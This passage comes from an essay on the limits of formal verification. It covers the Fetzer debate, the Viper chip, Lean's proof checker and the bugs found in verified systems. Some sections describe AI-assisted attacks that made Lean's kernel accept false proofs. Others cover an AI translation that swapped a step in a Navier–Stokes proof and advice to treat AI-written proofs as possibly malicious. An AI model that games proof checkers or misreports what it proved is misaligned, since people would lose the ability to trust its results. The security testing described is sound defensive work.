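Digital circuits make up for much of this by removing small physical errors at each gate, before they can add up. A gate that expects 5 volts and receives 4.6 treats the signal as a 1 and sends out a fresh 5 volts. The machine therefore tends either to match its model exactly or to depart from it by an unpredictable amount. It is most useful to know how often it departs, and people can count that. Overall this favors Barwise, because although requiring the model of a chip to be exactly right is a severe demand, engineers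 have built chips so that it usually is.

The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson, who had signed one of the critical letters in 1989, reaches a similar verdict on Fetzer in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025). He thinks the argument is valid only against someone who claims that verification makes testing unnecessary. The seL4 kernel's team doesn't claim this, and still tests the code that the proof assumes is correct, the kernel's speed, and whether its interface is what they intended. Fetzer said repeatedly that verification could exist as a branch of applied mathematics, so he and Barwise disagree about rather little.

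### What Barwise conceded to Smith

Barwise defended proofs about programs but said that they answer at most half of the question. Verifiers start with an algorithm and ask whether the machine carries it out, while people who depend on the system want to know whether it does its job in the world, which Barwise called computer system correctness. Citing Brian Smith, he wrote that establishing this also requires a reliable model of the surroundings and the user.

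Barwise was much less optimistic about these models. A good model of the user might have to include her beliefs about how the program works, what she is likely to want, and whether she can handle a mouse quickly. Modeling the computer or the solar system, he wrote, is "a piece of cake" by comparison. Many of the bugs in programs that reach the public come from situations that nobody anticipated, not from programming errors. In most cases people notice the mismatch and revise the model. Barwise doubted that this would be enough for air traffic control and missile defense, since after some mistakes "we may not be around".

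He therefore rejects Fetzer's pessimism but accepts most of Smith's. These views are consistent because the evidence for the two kinds of model differs so much. Manufacturers test the same chip design millions of times under controlled conditions, but nobody has a comparable record for a nuclear attack. McCarthy accepted that such models were necessary in his plan for a mathematical theory of pilots and airplanes, and Barwise complained that hardly anyone knew how to make good ones.

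### A specification that no machine can violate

Ladkin thought Fetzer's claim had a much shorter refutation, which he gave in five lines in another message of June 2019. Suppose a program's specification is logically true, for example "the alarm goes off or it doesn't". Every program on every machine satisfies this, so there is a one-step proof that the program is correct, and verification is possible. Ladkin concluded that Fetzer went wrong by leaving specifications out of his argument.

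This reply works against the bare statement that nobody can ever prove a physical system correct. But the specification remains true of the machine, even if the machine catches fire, because it excludes nothing. Once a specification forbids something that could physically happen, such as an alarm with no missile, logic alone can't rule that out, and the proof needs a premise about the hardware. Fetzer's main point therefore still holds when specifications are added to his argument.

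Every correctness proof establishes a statement with a clause like Ladkin's other device, "or the hardware has failed". Once a team has verified the multiplication program and everything beneath it down to the gates, the statement "either some gate has failed to behave as modeled, or the output is `m × n`" is logically true, and no fire or cosmic ray can make it false. Ladkin's specification, "the alarm goes off or it doesn't", is a limiting case of such a statement. Someone who learns that the gates are working can deduce from the multiplication statement that the output is right, but nothing she learns about the gates lets her deduce anything from Ladkin's specification.

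So Fetzer was right that only the whole "either-or" statement is certain, but that statement is still worth having, as his critics held. Ladkin gave talks on his refutation at Newcastle and Ulm in the early 1990s and sent a longer version to a journal. Dobson reviewed it unfavorably, and it was never published. Nearly thirty years later, Ladkin wrote that he still did not understand what people thought was wrong with it.

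### The Viper microprocessor

While the letters were appearing, a real product raised the question of what people could safely claim about proof. Both sides in the dispute cited work on it by Avra Cohn of Cambridge. The ten signatories recommended one of her reports as a current example of good work. Fetzer praised another of her papers for its sensitivity to the problems he had raised, although she had joined Paulson in rejecting his analysis.

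Cohn's subject was Viper, a 32-bit microprocessor from the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British Ministry of Defence laboratory at Malvern. Kershaw (1987), in *The VIPER Microprocessor*, explains that Viper was developed because computers could in principle prevent many accidents in aircraft, chemical plants and nuclear reactors, but were not reliable enough to be put in charge of human lives. Its designers kept the chip simple so that people could reason about it mathematically. According to Hansard (1988), the official record of debates, a minister told Parliament in April 1988 that he expected critical defense equipment to use Viper from the early 1990s.

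The designers described the chip at several levels of detail. The top level states what each instruction does to the memory and registers. The second describes the main steps the processor goes through, the third describes its larger blocks and the connections between them, and the last describes the individual gates, from which a factory can make the chip. A full proof would show that each description agrees with the one above it. Cohn completed the proof for the main steps and part of the proof for the blocks, but did not work on the gates. Paulson (2025) recalls in *Program verification is not all-or-nothing* that she felt other people were overselling her work, and that she took care to state in print that nobody had verified the design down to its lowest level or verified any part of how the chip starts up.

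Some of the difficulty came from matching one description of the processor to another. *Formal modeling and verification of microprocessors*, a later technical paper, notes that Cohn had to write her formal version of the block level from the designers' informal descriptions. A summary of the *VIPER project* in NASA's archive reports that most problems arose in moving between notations, as when the team had to match an English description to a formal one.

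NASA's Langley Research Center paid for an outside review by Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt. They were not hostile to proofs, since they worked at Computational Logic, a Texas company that specialized in verification and also employed Donald Good. The title of their *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor* (1991) describes the verification as partial. In the conference version, they acknowledge the great effort that had gone into Viper but find insufficient evidence that anyone had proved the gate-level design correct.

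By then the claim had reached customers. In July 1990 Randell, who had co-written the warning about overselling, circulated a press report headlined *User Threatens Court Action Over MoD Chip*. Teknis, an Australian company, was using Viper to control railway signals and crossings. It was threatening to sue for misrepresentation, and its targets included Charter Technologies, the British firm that held the ministry's commercial license.

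The ministry stood by its position in May 1991, when the minister Kenneth Carlisle told the MP Tam Dalyell, in reply to a question, that the chip had been verified by the best available methods (Hansard 1991). He said that the criticism from Cambridge concerned the rigor of the mathematical proof process, and added, "To date, no errors have been found in the VIPER design." That may well have been a good reason to buy the chip, but a record of no known errors is what ordinary testing provides, and "proved" suggests a different kind of reason. When Dalyell asked in June about the ministry's dealings with Charter, Carlisle had nothing to add.

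The missing part of the proof would have connected the formal gate-level and block-level descriptions, and a team with enough time could have supplied it, so this was neither Fetzer's gap nor Smith's. Charter sued the ministry in 1991, alleging that it had misrepresented what had been proved. The company went into liquidation before the trial, so the court never ruled on what a seller promises by calling a computer chip proved.

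## Whether a proof that nobody reads can be trusted

Even if Cohn had finished her proof of Viper down to the last gate, hardly any of the chip's customers could have read it, so they would have had to take somebody's word for it. Nine years before Fetzer's article, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that nobody will ever read the proof of any real program, and that an unread proof gives people no reason to believe the program works. They had in mind proofs that ran to dozens of pages, while AI systems now write proofs that run to millions of lines.

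### How people come to believe a theorem

De Millo and colleagues began by pointing out that mathematicians' proofs often turn out to be wrong. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colors are enough for any map stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw. More recently, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. A third group then produced a proof that supported the American result, and the Japanese group went away to consider the matter further.

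De Millo and colleagues argued that a proof settles little until other people have worked on it. Its author explains it at a blackboard, and referees read it. Other mathematicians restate it in their own terms, generalize it and use it to prove other theorems. If the theorem is wrong, one of them will probably run into trouble. Mathematicians don't do this with a proof about a program, because it is an enormously long chain of trivial steps. "Nobody is ever going to read it," De Millo and colleagues wrote, so people can only accept it on faith or ignore it. Parnas had much the same doubt about long proofs.

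De Millo and colleagues also considered having a machine write the proof. A programmer feeds in a 300-line program and gets back 20,000 lines of proof and the message "VERIFIED". He still doesn't know how the program will behave outside the limits its designers assumed, and designers who believe that a system can't fail tend to leave out its safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a language meant for verification, had already left out provisions for handling errors because they expected verified programs to have none. Paulson's 2025 verdict on Fetzer fits this warning too. He called Fetzer's argument a good one against people who think that verification replaces testing. But De Millo and colleagues doubted that a large program would ever be verified. They argued that every large program is imperfect, so the message would always be "NOT VERIFIED".

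### The claim that verification would scale up

They found only one defense of verification at all attractive, that it would grow from small algorithms to large systems. In this account, researchers would verify harder and harder small algorithms, and people would read those proofs like any other mathematics. Since large systems consist of small algorithms, the proof of a large system would be the sum of many short, readable proofs.

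De Millo and colleagues accepted that people would read proofs about algorithms, but denied that large systems are made of algorithms. They cited an estimate that more than half the code in a working system consists of user interfaces and error messages. An algorithm's specification is short and can last for centuries, but a real system's specification may be as long as the system and change every day. The payroll of the French national railway, for example, used more than 3,000 pay rates. A one-line change can also wreck a system, so nobody can assume that a proof of one version will carry over to the next. If proofs have little to do with one another, nobody has a reason to read anyone else's, and no community of readers will form.

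Parts of the argument in "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" have aged badly. Computers have since checked correctness proofs for seL4 and xv6. The paper imagined a proof with about 67 lines for each line of program, and the real proof of xv6 has about 240. The paper was right that such proofs would be tedious, but wrong that the tedium would stop people from writing them. Communities have also formed around these proofs. Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura started in 2013, has a shared mathematical library, Mathlib. According to the Lean team's slides of June 2026, more than 750 people have contributed over 270,000 theorems. The slides also describe proofs about SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, that are kept up to date as engineers rewrite the code for new hardware.

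Still, most of that community formed around mathematics, where other people can use a theorem. Kaashoek and Zeldovich did not even inspect their own proof of xv6. Any good reason to believe that proof has to come from something other than people reading it.

### What a proof checker does

One step in the proof of the multiplication program was that if `p = m × i` before a pass through the loop, then `p + m = m × (i + 1)`. Written out for a machine, it looks something like this:

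1. `p = m × i` (the invariant, assumed)
2. `p + m = m × i + m` (add `m` to both sides of line 1)
3. `m × (i + 1) = m × i + m` (a law of arithmetic, proved earlier)
4. `p + m = m × (i + 1)` (lines 2 and 3, whose right-hand sides are the same)

A proof checker looks up the rule named on each line and compares symbols. For line 4, it confirms that the right-hand sides of lines 2 and 3 match exactly. This requires no understanding of multiplication, and the checker does not have to find the proof, which is the hard part. It applies the same test to line 10 million as to line 1. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively in this way, down to the foundations of mathematics. Hales lists the four-color theorem, whose proof Kempe got wrong, among the theorems that now have a formal proof.

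People build such proofs in a program called a proof assistant. It can be very large, but only one part of it, the kernel, determines what counts as a theorem. (This kernel is unrelated to operating system kernels like seL4.) Paulson describes the classic design, which is half a century old, in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), a post on his blog Machine Logic. Robin Milner created a programming language in which theorems are a kind of data that only the kernel can make. One kernel function might take the theorem "A" and the theorem "if A then B", check that the two A's match, and return the theorem "B". Everything outside the kernel only suggests steps. If a search program or an AI suggests a bad step, the proof fails, but no false theorem results.

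A strong reply to De Millo and colleagues is that people don't have to read each proof if they can study the one fairly small program that checks them all. That program also gets much the same kind of treatment that De Millo's group thought a theorem needed, since thousands of people use it, some try to break it, and others write their own versions and compare the results.

Lean differs in that it stores each proof as a complete object, which matters for its recent faults because a second, independently written checker can go through the same proof. Lean's developers also provide a tool called comparator for proofs from untrusted sources. A person writes the intended statement in one file, and comparator tests whether the proof in another file establishes exactly that statement, uses only permitted axioms, and passes the kernel. According to comparator's documentation, the user must still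 trust the kernel, the sandbox that keeps the submitted file from tampering with the test, the operating system and the hardware.

### Thirteen million lines

In August 2026, a team of Claude agents took eleven days to write a complete Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the proof contains 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 450 days. People occasionally suggested priorities to the agents, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

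The agents did some of the reading themselves. Before an agent tried to prove a statement, others usually checked whether it was true, and they caught several false ones. On the last day, one agent objected to a lemma that another had approved, and the agent that had approved it found that it had canceled a term on the wrong side of an equation. These reviews resemble the social process that De Millo and colleagues described, but they mainly saved effort, because the kernel would not have accepted a proof of a false lemma.

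The team then rebuilt everything from source as a single project, set up to fail if the final theorem used any axiom beyond Lean's standard three or contained a `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. Comparator confirmed the statement and replayed the proof through Lean's kernel. Nanoda, an independent version of that kernel written in a different programming language, also accepted the whole proof. A clean build takes almost six hours on 96 processor cores. By comparison, according to Anthropic, several mathematicians worked for two months on the proof Andrew Wiles presented in 1993 before a question from one of them exposed a gap, which took Wiles another year to repair.

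In other ways the proof is what De Millo and colleagues expected. Claude itself judged it "not readable as mathematics". About two in five theorem statements in its proof files repeat a statement in another file word for word. Moving the proof from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 26 percent of the files, and 19 percent needed individual repair. Kevin Buzzard, who leads a human project to formalize the same theorem, still thought the result was robust enough for others to build on.

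In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman objects to trusting such proofs. He believes results that Lean has verified, but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" and says he doesn't know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. That is a reasonable standard for knowledge, but few people could meet it for Wiles's paper either. Most people who believe Fermat's Last Theorem rely on a handful of experts. Relying on a checker is at least no worse in principle, and anyone with enough computing power can run the check again. Whether it is better in practice depends on how often checkers are wrong.

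### The faults in Lean

In the summer of 2026 people began using AI systems to attack Lean's kernel and found several ways to make it accept a proof of `False`, from which every other statement follows.

The first bug was fairly harmless. Lean's release notes (2026) for 22 July credit its discovery to Patrick Hulin, working with the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel had not checked whether one kind of definition contained undefined variables. Only a hostile program running in the same process as the kernel could exploit this, and such a program could already cheat in cruder ways. The bug did not affect Comparator.

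The second was worse. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Kumar's proof had no missing steps, and both Lean and a slightly old version of nanoda accepted it.

De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, traces the bug to how Lean's kernel handled some recursive data types. Lean lets people define a data type in terms of itself, sometimes inside another type, as when a tree is an item together with a list of trees. For these nested definitions, the kernel builds an auxiliary type. If the outer type had a parameter that its construction rules never used, the kernel dropped that parameter from the auxiliary type before checking it. Kumar's file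 put an invalid expression in such a parameter. Lean's ordinary front end would have caught it, but the file sent the definition directly to the kernel. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False` and reported it, and the developers had a fix an hour later.

Nanoda did check that parameter, but it had an unrelated fault. When an expression took a field out of a record, nanoda did not verify the name of the record's type, so the old version accepted the invalid expression that Lean never inspected. Nanoda's author had fixed this a week before the report about Lean, and Lean's notice of 28 July 2026 urged anyone who deals with hostile proofs to update both checkers. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. A third checker, lean4lean, was not independent of the official kernel here,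 because its code for these types was a port of the official code and had the same fault.

Paulson concluded from this that stored proofs are like a spare car towed on a trailer that breaks down along with the first. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported a partial counterexample. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI specialized in cybersecurity to find further mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) show that at least one of these would have got past comparator if the user had not run nanoda too. Researchers found these mistakes by looking for them, so Paulson may still be right that no second checker has caught an error in ordinary use. But running nanoda would have exposed anyone who exploited one. Nanoda has had mistakes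 too. Lean's *Test "nat-rec-rules"*, part of a public collection of tests for checkers, preserves a proof of `False` that nanoda accepted until its author fixed the checker.

Paulson also criticized the size of Lean's kernel. A kernel is easy to study only if it is small. Older systems build in very few basic rules and derive the rest outside the kernel, whereas Lean's kernel includes complicated features such as these data types. The July fault was in one of those features, which supports his criticism.

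Lean 4.34.0, released on September 14, fixed three more kernel faults that adversarial testing with AI had uncovered, according to its release notes (2026). The same month, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, by the security company Trail of Bits, presented a very short false proof that Lean had marked as checked. The error came from a mismatch between two versions of a function that extracts part of a string, not from the kernel. When asked for a one-character piece at an extremely distant position, the version defined in Lean's logic returned an empty string, while the compiled version returned the whole string. A proof could use both answers to conclude that an empty string equals a non-empty one.

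Lean accepted the compiled answer through a command called `native_decide`, which runs compiled code and adopts the result as an axiom. That makes the compiler part of the trusted base, where Hoare had put it in 1969. Listing the axioms behind the false theorem in Lean would have shown an extra one, and comparator allows only axioms its user has approved. Trail of Bits found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and repaired the rest within five days. A test release dated 10 August contained the patch.

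### Proving the checker correct

Lean's developers have since applied verification to the checkers themselves. In *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, De Moura (2026) announced in October that Lean came with four additional checkers. One of them, con-leche, has a consistency proof, which shows that whatever it accepts has a model in set theory. It therefore can't accept a proof of `False` unless set theory is inconsistent. Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof, under close supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner.

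The official Lean kernel checked that proof. This circularity is not a serious problem, because the faults found in July needed a file built to exploit them, and a proof about con-leche has no reason to contain such an exploit. But the proof covers only con-leche's checking method, and a compiler could still translate that method wrongly. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the Rust version follows the same method. The two versions depend on different compilers, which are unlikely to share a fault.

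When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) counts 36 checkers in the developers' public collection and says he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a fault in Lean without being asked to. But Lean's manual still advises people to treat unreviewed AI-written proofs the same way as malicious ones.

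Large proofs are still difficult to check, even for machines. One recent proof exceeds 50 million lines, and de Moura says that the current way of running external checkers doesn't scale to proofs that large.

### What a person still has to read

All these checkers test whether a proof establishes a statement. In December, *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Karazoupis, 2026) showed how little this helps when the statement is wrong. Karazoupis wrote a misleading version of Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. In effect, his version required the sum minus the even number to be 0, instead of requiring the two to be equal.

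In ordinary arithmetic those are the same condition. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero, much as Hoare's toy machine stayed at its largest number. The primes 3 and 3 add up to 6, and 6 − 20 is 0 in Lean, so 3 and 3 count as a solution for 20, and for every other even number from 6 up. Six checkers correctly accepted the proof, because the Lean statement is true. Karazoupis tested 999,998 targets, and the two primes actually added up to the target in only one case, 6.

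A person who read that statement and knew how Lean subtracts could have spotted the problem in a minute. So someone has to read the statement, then the definitions it uses, then the definitions those use, until everything left is familiar. They also have to check the list of axioms. They can leave the proof to the machine, along with any definitions that appear only in it.

For Fermat's Last Theorem, this is very little reading. The proof contains thousands of definitions about curves and modular forms, and some of them are narrower than the usual ones. The narrower definitions can't weaken the final theorem, because its statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers. But the proof also includes special cases of theorems by Mazur and Ribet, and anyone who wanted to use one of those would have to read its definitions carefully.

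A paper can also be unsound even if a Lean file accompanies it. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with the Lean version and found that the two do not correspond. An AI that translates an argument can repair or replace a step. The Lean theorem is still proved, but readers who want to rely on the paper's argument have to check the paper. Checking in Lean does seem to matter. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, about 45 percent of them with Lean code, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that the three withdrawn so far, because of a sign error, had none.

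Programs are harder, because their statements usually mention more than whole numbers. The Lean team's slides give a fairly easy case. An AI converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that compressing any data and then decompressing it gives back the original, as long as the result fits within a size limit. The theorem is short and easy to understand, but it would also be true of a program that "compressed" every file by leaving it unchanged. To rule that out, a person has to read the code, prove something further, or run the ordinary tests, as this project did.

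The theorem about xv6 is harder to understand because it relies on a description of eight processor cores, their memory and what happens when the power fails. For missile defense software, the reader would have to understand the specification of the whole system. If De Millo and colleagues were right that such specifications are often as long as the systems themselves, then even with a proof checker to check the proof, people would still have to read millions of lines of specification, which nobody would do.

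## Where formally verified systems have failed

If a verified program does something wrong even though its proof is valid, the fault must lie outside what the proof covers. The specification may be wrong or incomplete, an assumption about the environment may be false, or the trusted base or neighboring unproved code may contain a mistake. A report that every bug was outside the proof is therefore unsurprising. It is more useful to know how many bugs there were, which of these faults caused them, and whether ordinary software does any better.

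### Thirteen vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries

Libcrux and hpke-rs are software libraries from the company Cryspen that other programs use to encrypt messages and to make and check digital signatures. Cryspen advertises libcrux as formally verified and has proved parts of it correct in F*, a programming language that can also be used to write proofs. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes thirteen vulnerabilities in the two libraries, eleven of them new.

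Nine bugs were in code that nobody had verified, and several were simple mistakes. Many encryption schemes combine the key with a nonce, a value that must never repeat under the same key. Hpke-rs derived its nonces from a 32-bit message counter, so after about 4.3 billion messages the counter went back to zero and the nonces began to repeat, which can let an attacker read messages. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026) explains that the code's check for this could not work because it compared the counter with a limit that no 32-bit number can reach.

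In another case, a verified decryption routine correctly reported an error when it received a damaged message, and the unverified code around it crashed as a result. Somebody had written a line that would have handled the error but left it disabled.

Libcrux also mishandled ML-DSA, a new US standard for digital signatures meant to withstand quantum computers. At one of the standard's security levels, the program has to reject any signature containing a value of 130,994 or more. A programmer had doubled a constant, which raised the limit to 262,066. The signature format can't represent values above 131,072, so the check never rejected anything, according to Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026).

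At least one of the nine, a byte-order mix-up, caused harm in real use by making decryption fail in the messaging app Signal.

The other four vulnerabilities are more interesting, because they were in the specifications and proofs. One concerns ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys, which rounds numbers to make them shorter and later expands them again. To expand a number `y` that was shortened to `d` bits, the standard multiplies it by 3329/2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to round a division is to add half the divisor first and then drop the remainder, which gives

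`(3329 × y + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d`

Libcrux's specification had 1664 in place of 2^(d−1). That is half of 3329, and it is the right number in the neighboring formula for shortening, which divides by 3329. For `d` = 4 and `y` = 0, the correct answer is 0, but the specification gives 1664/16, or 104. (The firm's account says that the specification is wrong for every input at all five values of `d` it lists. That's a slight exaggeration, since at `d` = 11 both formulas turn 0 into 0.)

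The running program used the correct formula, so it disagreed with the specification. Anyone who tried to finish the proof that the two matched would have got stuck and found the mistake. Nobody did, because Cryspen's build settings made the tool accept the match without proof. The encryption specification also left out a conversion step that the program performed correctly, and this went unnoticed for the same reason.

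A lemma in the same library claimed that certain 12-bit numbers, which can be as high as 4,095, each fit in a single bit. Cryspen's documentation listed the module containing it as fully verified. But the build skipped slow modules by default, and Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* reports that no automated run ever included them. (The firm's posts now call Cryspen "CE Labs".)

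The last of the four bugs was in the trusted base. To reason about code that uses special processor instructions, verifiers have to describe what each one does, and the description of one multiplication instruction returned `x` times `x` instead of `x` times `y`. The processor itself multiplies correctly, so no user got a wrong answer, but people were supposed to base proofs on that description.

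### Cryspen's reply and its critic's interests

A week after the first findings, Cryspen's chief research scientist responded in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He writes that in project after project, bugs have appeared in the unverified code surrounding the verified parts, while large verified parts have remained free of them. His main evidence is HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. It has 245,000 lines of verified F*, from which a tool generates 135,000 lines of C and assembly language. It also has 1,800 lines of unverified C. In nine years, its developers twice found mistakes in the specifications, while users more often found bugs in the unverified C.

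Bhargavan also wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code. Kobeissi replied with the two wrong specifications and the false lemma.

Bhargavan and Kobeissi were partly arguing about different things. None of the four mistakes in specifications and proofs made the software give a wrong answer, so Bhargavan's claim holds if "verified code" means the program itself. But Kobeissi had shown that the documentation claimed a proof that no automated run had checked, and customers can find out what the proofs cover only from the documentation. RustSec's May 2026 advisory, *Signature Verification on AVX2 Platforms Mishandles Edge Case*, may also undermine Bhargavan's claim. It reports that libcrux could accept an invalid ML-DSA signature if an attacker had also created the key, though it isn't clear whether any proof covered the function at fault.

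Kobeissi has a commercial interest in the matter because he works at Symbolic Software, which released a direct competitor to hpke-rs in May. Its announcement, *hpke-ng* (2026), advertises the new library's speed against hpke-rs and gives the bugs in hpke-rs as a reason for writing it. This is a good reason to discount the evaluative language in his posts, but anyone can check the bugs, and Cryspen fixed several of them and credited him with reporting one.

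His firm has also published results favorable to Cryspen. Symbolic Software's *Crucible* (2026) describes a set of tests based on mistakes found in real audits. Libcrux passed all 54 of the ML-KEM tests that the firm could run on it, while four other libraries failed at least two each.

Bernstein (2026), an outside expert, did not consider the faults in checking ML-DSA signatures severe, because they don't let an attacker forge a signature on a new message. In *Exploiting ML-DSA bugs*, he mentions them mainly to show that a library described as verified can still have vulnerabilities.

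Kobeissi compared libcrux with the verified parts of Amazon's cryptographic library and found the same types of failure in both. But Amazon documented what its proofs covered and ran them automatically. The false lemma in libcrux would not have lasted long under those practices, so at least some of the trouble came from how people managed the proofs.

### Fuzzing a verified compression library

Lean-zip is a compression library that AI agents wrote in Lean. They proved that decompressing its output recovers the original data, for data under a gigabyte. In the spring of 2026, Kiran Gopinathan had an AI agent try to break the library by fuzzing it, which means running it on huge numbers of strange inputs to see whether it crashes.

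*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes using a Claude agent to test a formally verified compression program. The theorems and documentation were removed first, in case the agent gave up on learning that the code was verified. The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours while other tools checked for memory errors. It also wrote 48 test files by hand, modeled on known attacks against ordinary compression software. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified application code, but it had found two bugs elsewhere.

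One bug was in Lean's runtime, the code that every compiled Lean program depends on. To store an array of `n` bytes, the runtime allocated `n + 24` bytes of memory, computing the sum in 64 bits. If `n` is 2^64 − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23. The runtime then allocates 23 bytes and tries to read a practically unlimited amount of data into them. A 156-byte file could trigger the bug, which was present in every version of Lean up to that time.

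The other bug was in lean-zip's code for reading ZIP archives, which nobody had proved anything about. The code used the content size listed in the file without checking it, so a tiny file with a listed size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

Gopinathan considers the positive result the remarkable one, but it is weaker evidence for the proofs than it first appears. Lean manages memory automatically, as Java and Python do, so memory errors would be rare even in unverified Lean code. The tools mainly checked for crashes and memory errors, while the theorem is about whether data survive compression and decompression. To test the theorem, someone would have to compress and decompress millions of files and compare the results with the originals.

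Both bugs were in software that the proof took for granted or didn't mention. A translator can cause the same trouble, because a proof about translated code applies to the original only if the translation is correct. Libcrux is written in Rust, and a tool called hax translates it into F*, where the proofs are. In *Verification Facade*, Kobeissi (2026) demonstrated the risk with five deliberately insecure programs that passed their tests and went through hax without a warning.

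### Three distributed systems and a compiler

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known study of failures in formally verified systems. It examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. All three had machine-checked proofs. The team reviewed and tested the code and found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

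Eleven of the 16 bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code between a verified program and the operating system, which handles tasks such as sending packets and saving files. Three were in specifications. MIT's lecture notes on the paper, *Study of correctness of verified systems*, give the example of whether a specification promises that the system will carry out a request at most once. The remaining two were in verification tools, one of which could report that a program had passed when the prover had crashed.

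*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* also reports that the team found no mistakes in the protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, despite looking specifically for them during a search of more than eight months. Such protocols are notoriously hard to get right, and the verifiers had concentrated on them. Faria (2017) quoted this result on a system safety mailing list because he thought people might otherwise get the wrong impression.

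Compilers provide an even better comparison, because researchers have put a verified one and several ordinary ones through the same test. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the original program requires. Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah included it in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011). They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If the results differ, at least one compiler is wrong. Over three years the team reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes crashed and sometimes silently produced wrong code.

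Early versions of the verified compiler CompCert had bugs in their unverified front end that made them generate wrong code. When compiling large programs for PowerPC processors, CompCert could also produce an instruction with the number −44,432 in a 16-bit field whose minimum is −32,768. Its formal description of the processor omitted this limit because the developers assumed that the assembler, which processes the compiler's output, would reject numbers that didn't fit. The assembler did reject them, so nobody got wrong code from this problem, but the proof had not ruled out the invalid instructions.

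The proved parts of CompCert did much better. The Utah team found bugs in the middle stages of every other compiler they tested, which rearrange programs to run faster, but none in CompCert's. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, they could no longer make CompCert's development version produce wrong code.

### A Wi-Fi handshake with a valid security proof

When a phone joins a protected Wi-Fi network, it exchanges four messages with the access point so that both can agree on a fresh key. In 2005, Changhua He and colleagues at Stanford proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. This was a proof about a protocol and not about any particular program. Twelve years later Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens, two Belgian researchers, described in *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (2017) how an attacker within radio range could decrypt traffic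 anyway. The attack is known as KRACK, and every Wi-Fi device they tested was vulnerable to some form of it. It works like this:

1. The phone receives the third message, installs the key, and sends the fourth. It begins to encrypt data, using a packet counter as the nonce.
2. The attacker blocks the fourth message. The access point thinks its third message got lost and sends it again.
3. The phone accepts the repeated message, installs the same key a second time, and resets its packet counter.
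4. The phone now encrypts new data with nonces it has already used under that key.

The damage is the same as when the counter in hpke-rs wraps around. The key and nonce together determine a stream of bits `k`, and the phone combines it with a message `m₁` by an operation called exclusive or, written ⊕, to get the encrypted text `m₁ ⊕ k`. If it encrypts `m₂` with the same `k`, an eavesdropper can combine the two encrypted texts. Since `k ⊕ k` is zero, the stream cancels out:

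`(m₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (m₂ ⊕ k) = m₁ ⊕ m₂`

Anyone who can guess `m₁`, which is often routine network traffic, can then work out `m₂`.

Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out that the attack doesn't contradict the proof, since the attacker never learns the key and both sides are who they claim to be. But the proof's model did not include key installation, so nobody could have used it to check whether a phone might install the same key twice. Of the failures here, this is probably the closest to the moonrise at Thule, because the proof was valid and experts had examined the protocol for years, but the model left out the event that mattered.

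### Sorting the failures

The three studies with countable bugs and the Wi-Fi case give the following totals.

| System | Wrong or missing specification | False environment assumption | Trusted base or unproved code |
|---|---|---|---|
| libcrux and hpke-rs | 2 | 0 | 11 |
| lean-zip | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 3 | 0 | 13 |
| Wi-Fi handshake | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The false lemma in libcrux counts as unproved here because nobody had checked its proof. Some of the other classifications are debatable. For example, Gopinathan calls the archive bug in lean-zip a missing specification, which is also reasonable.

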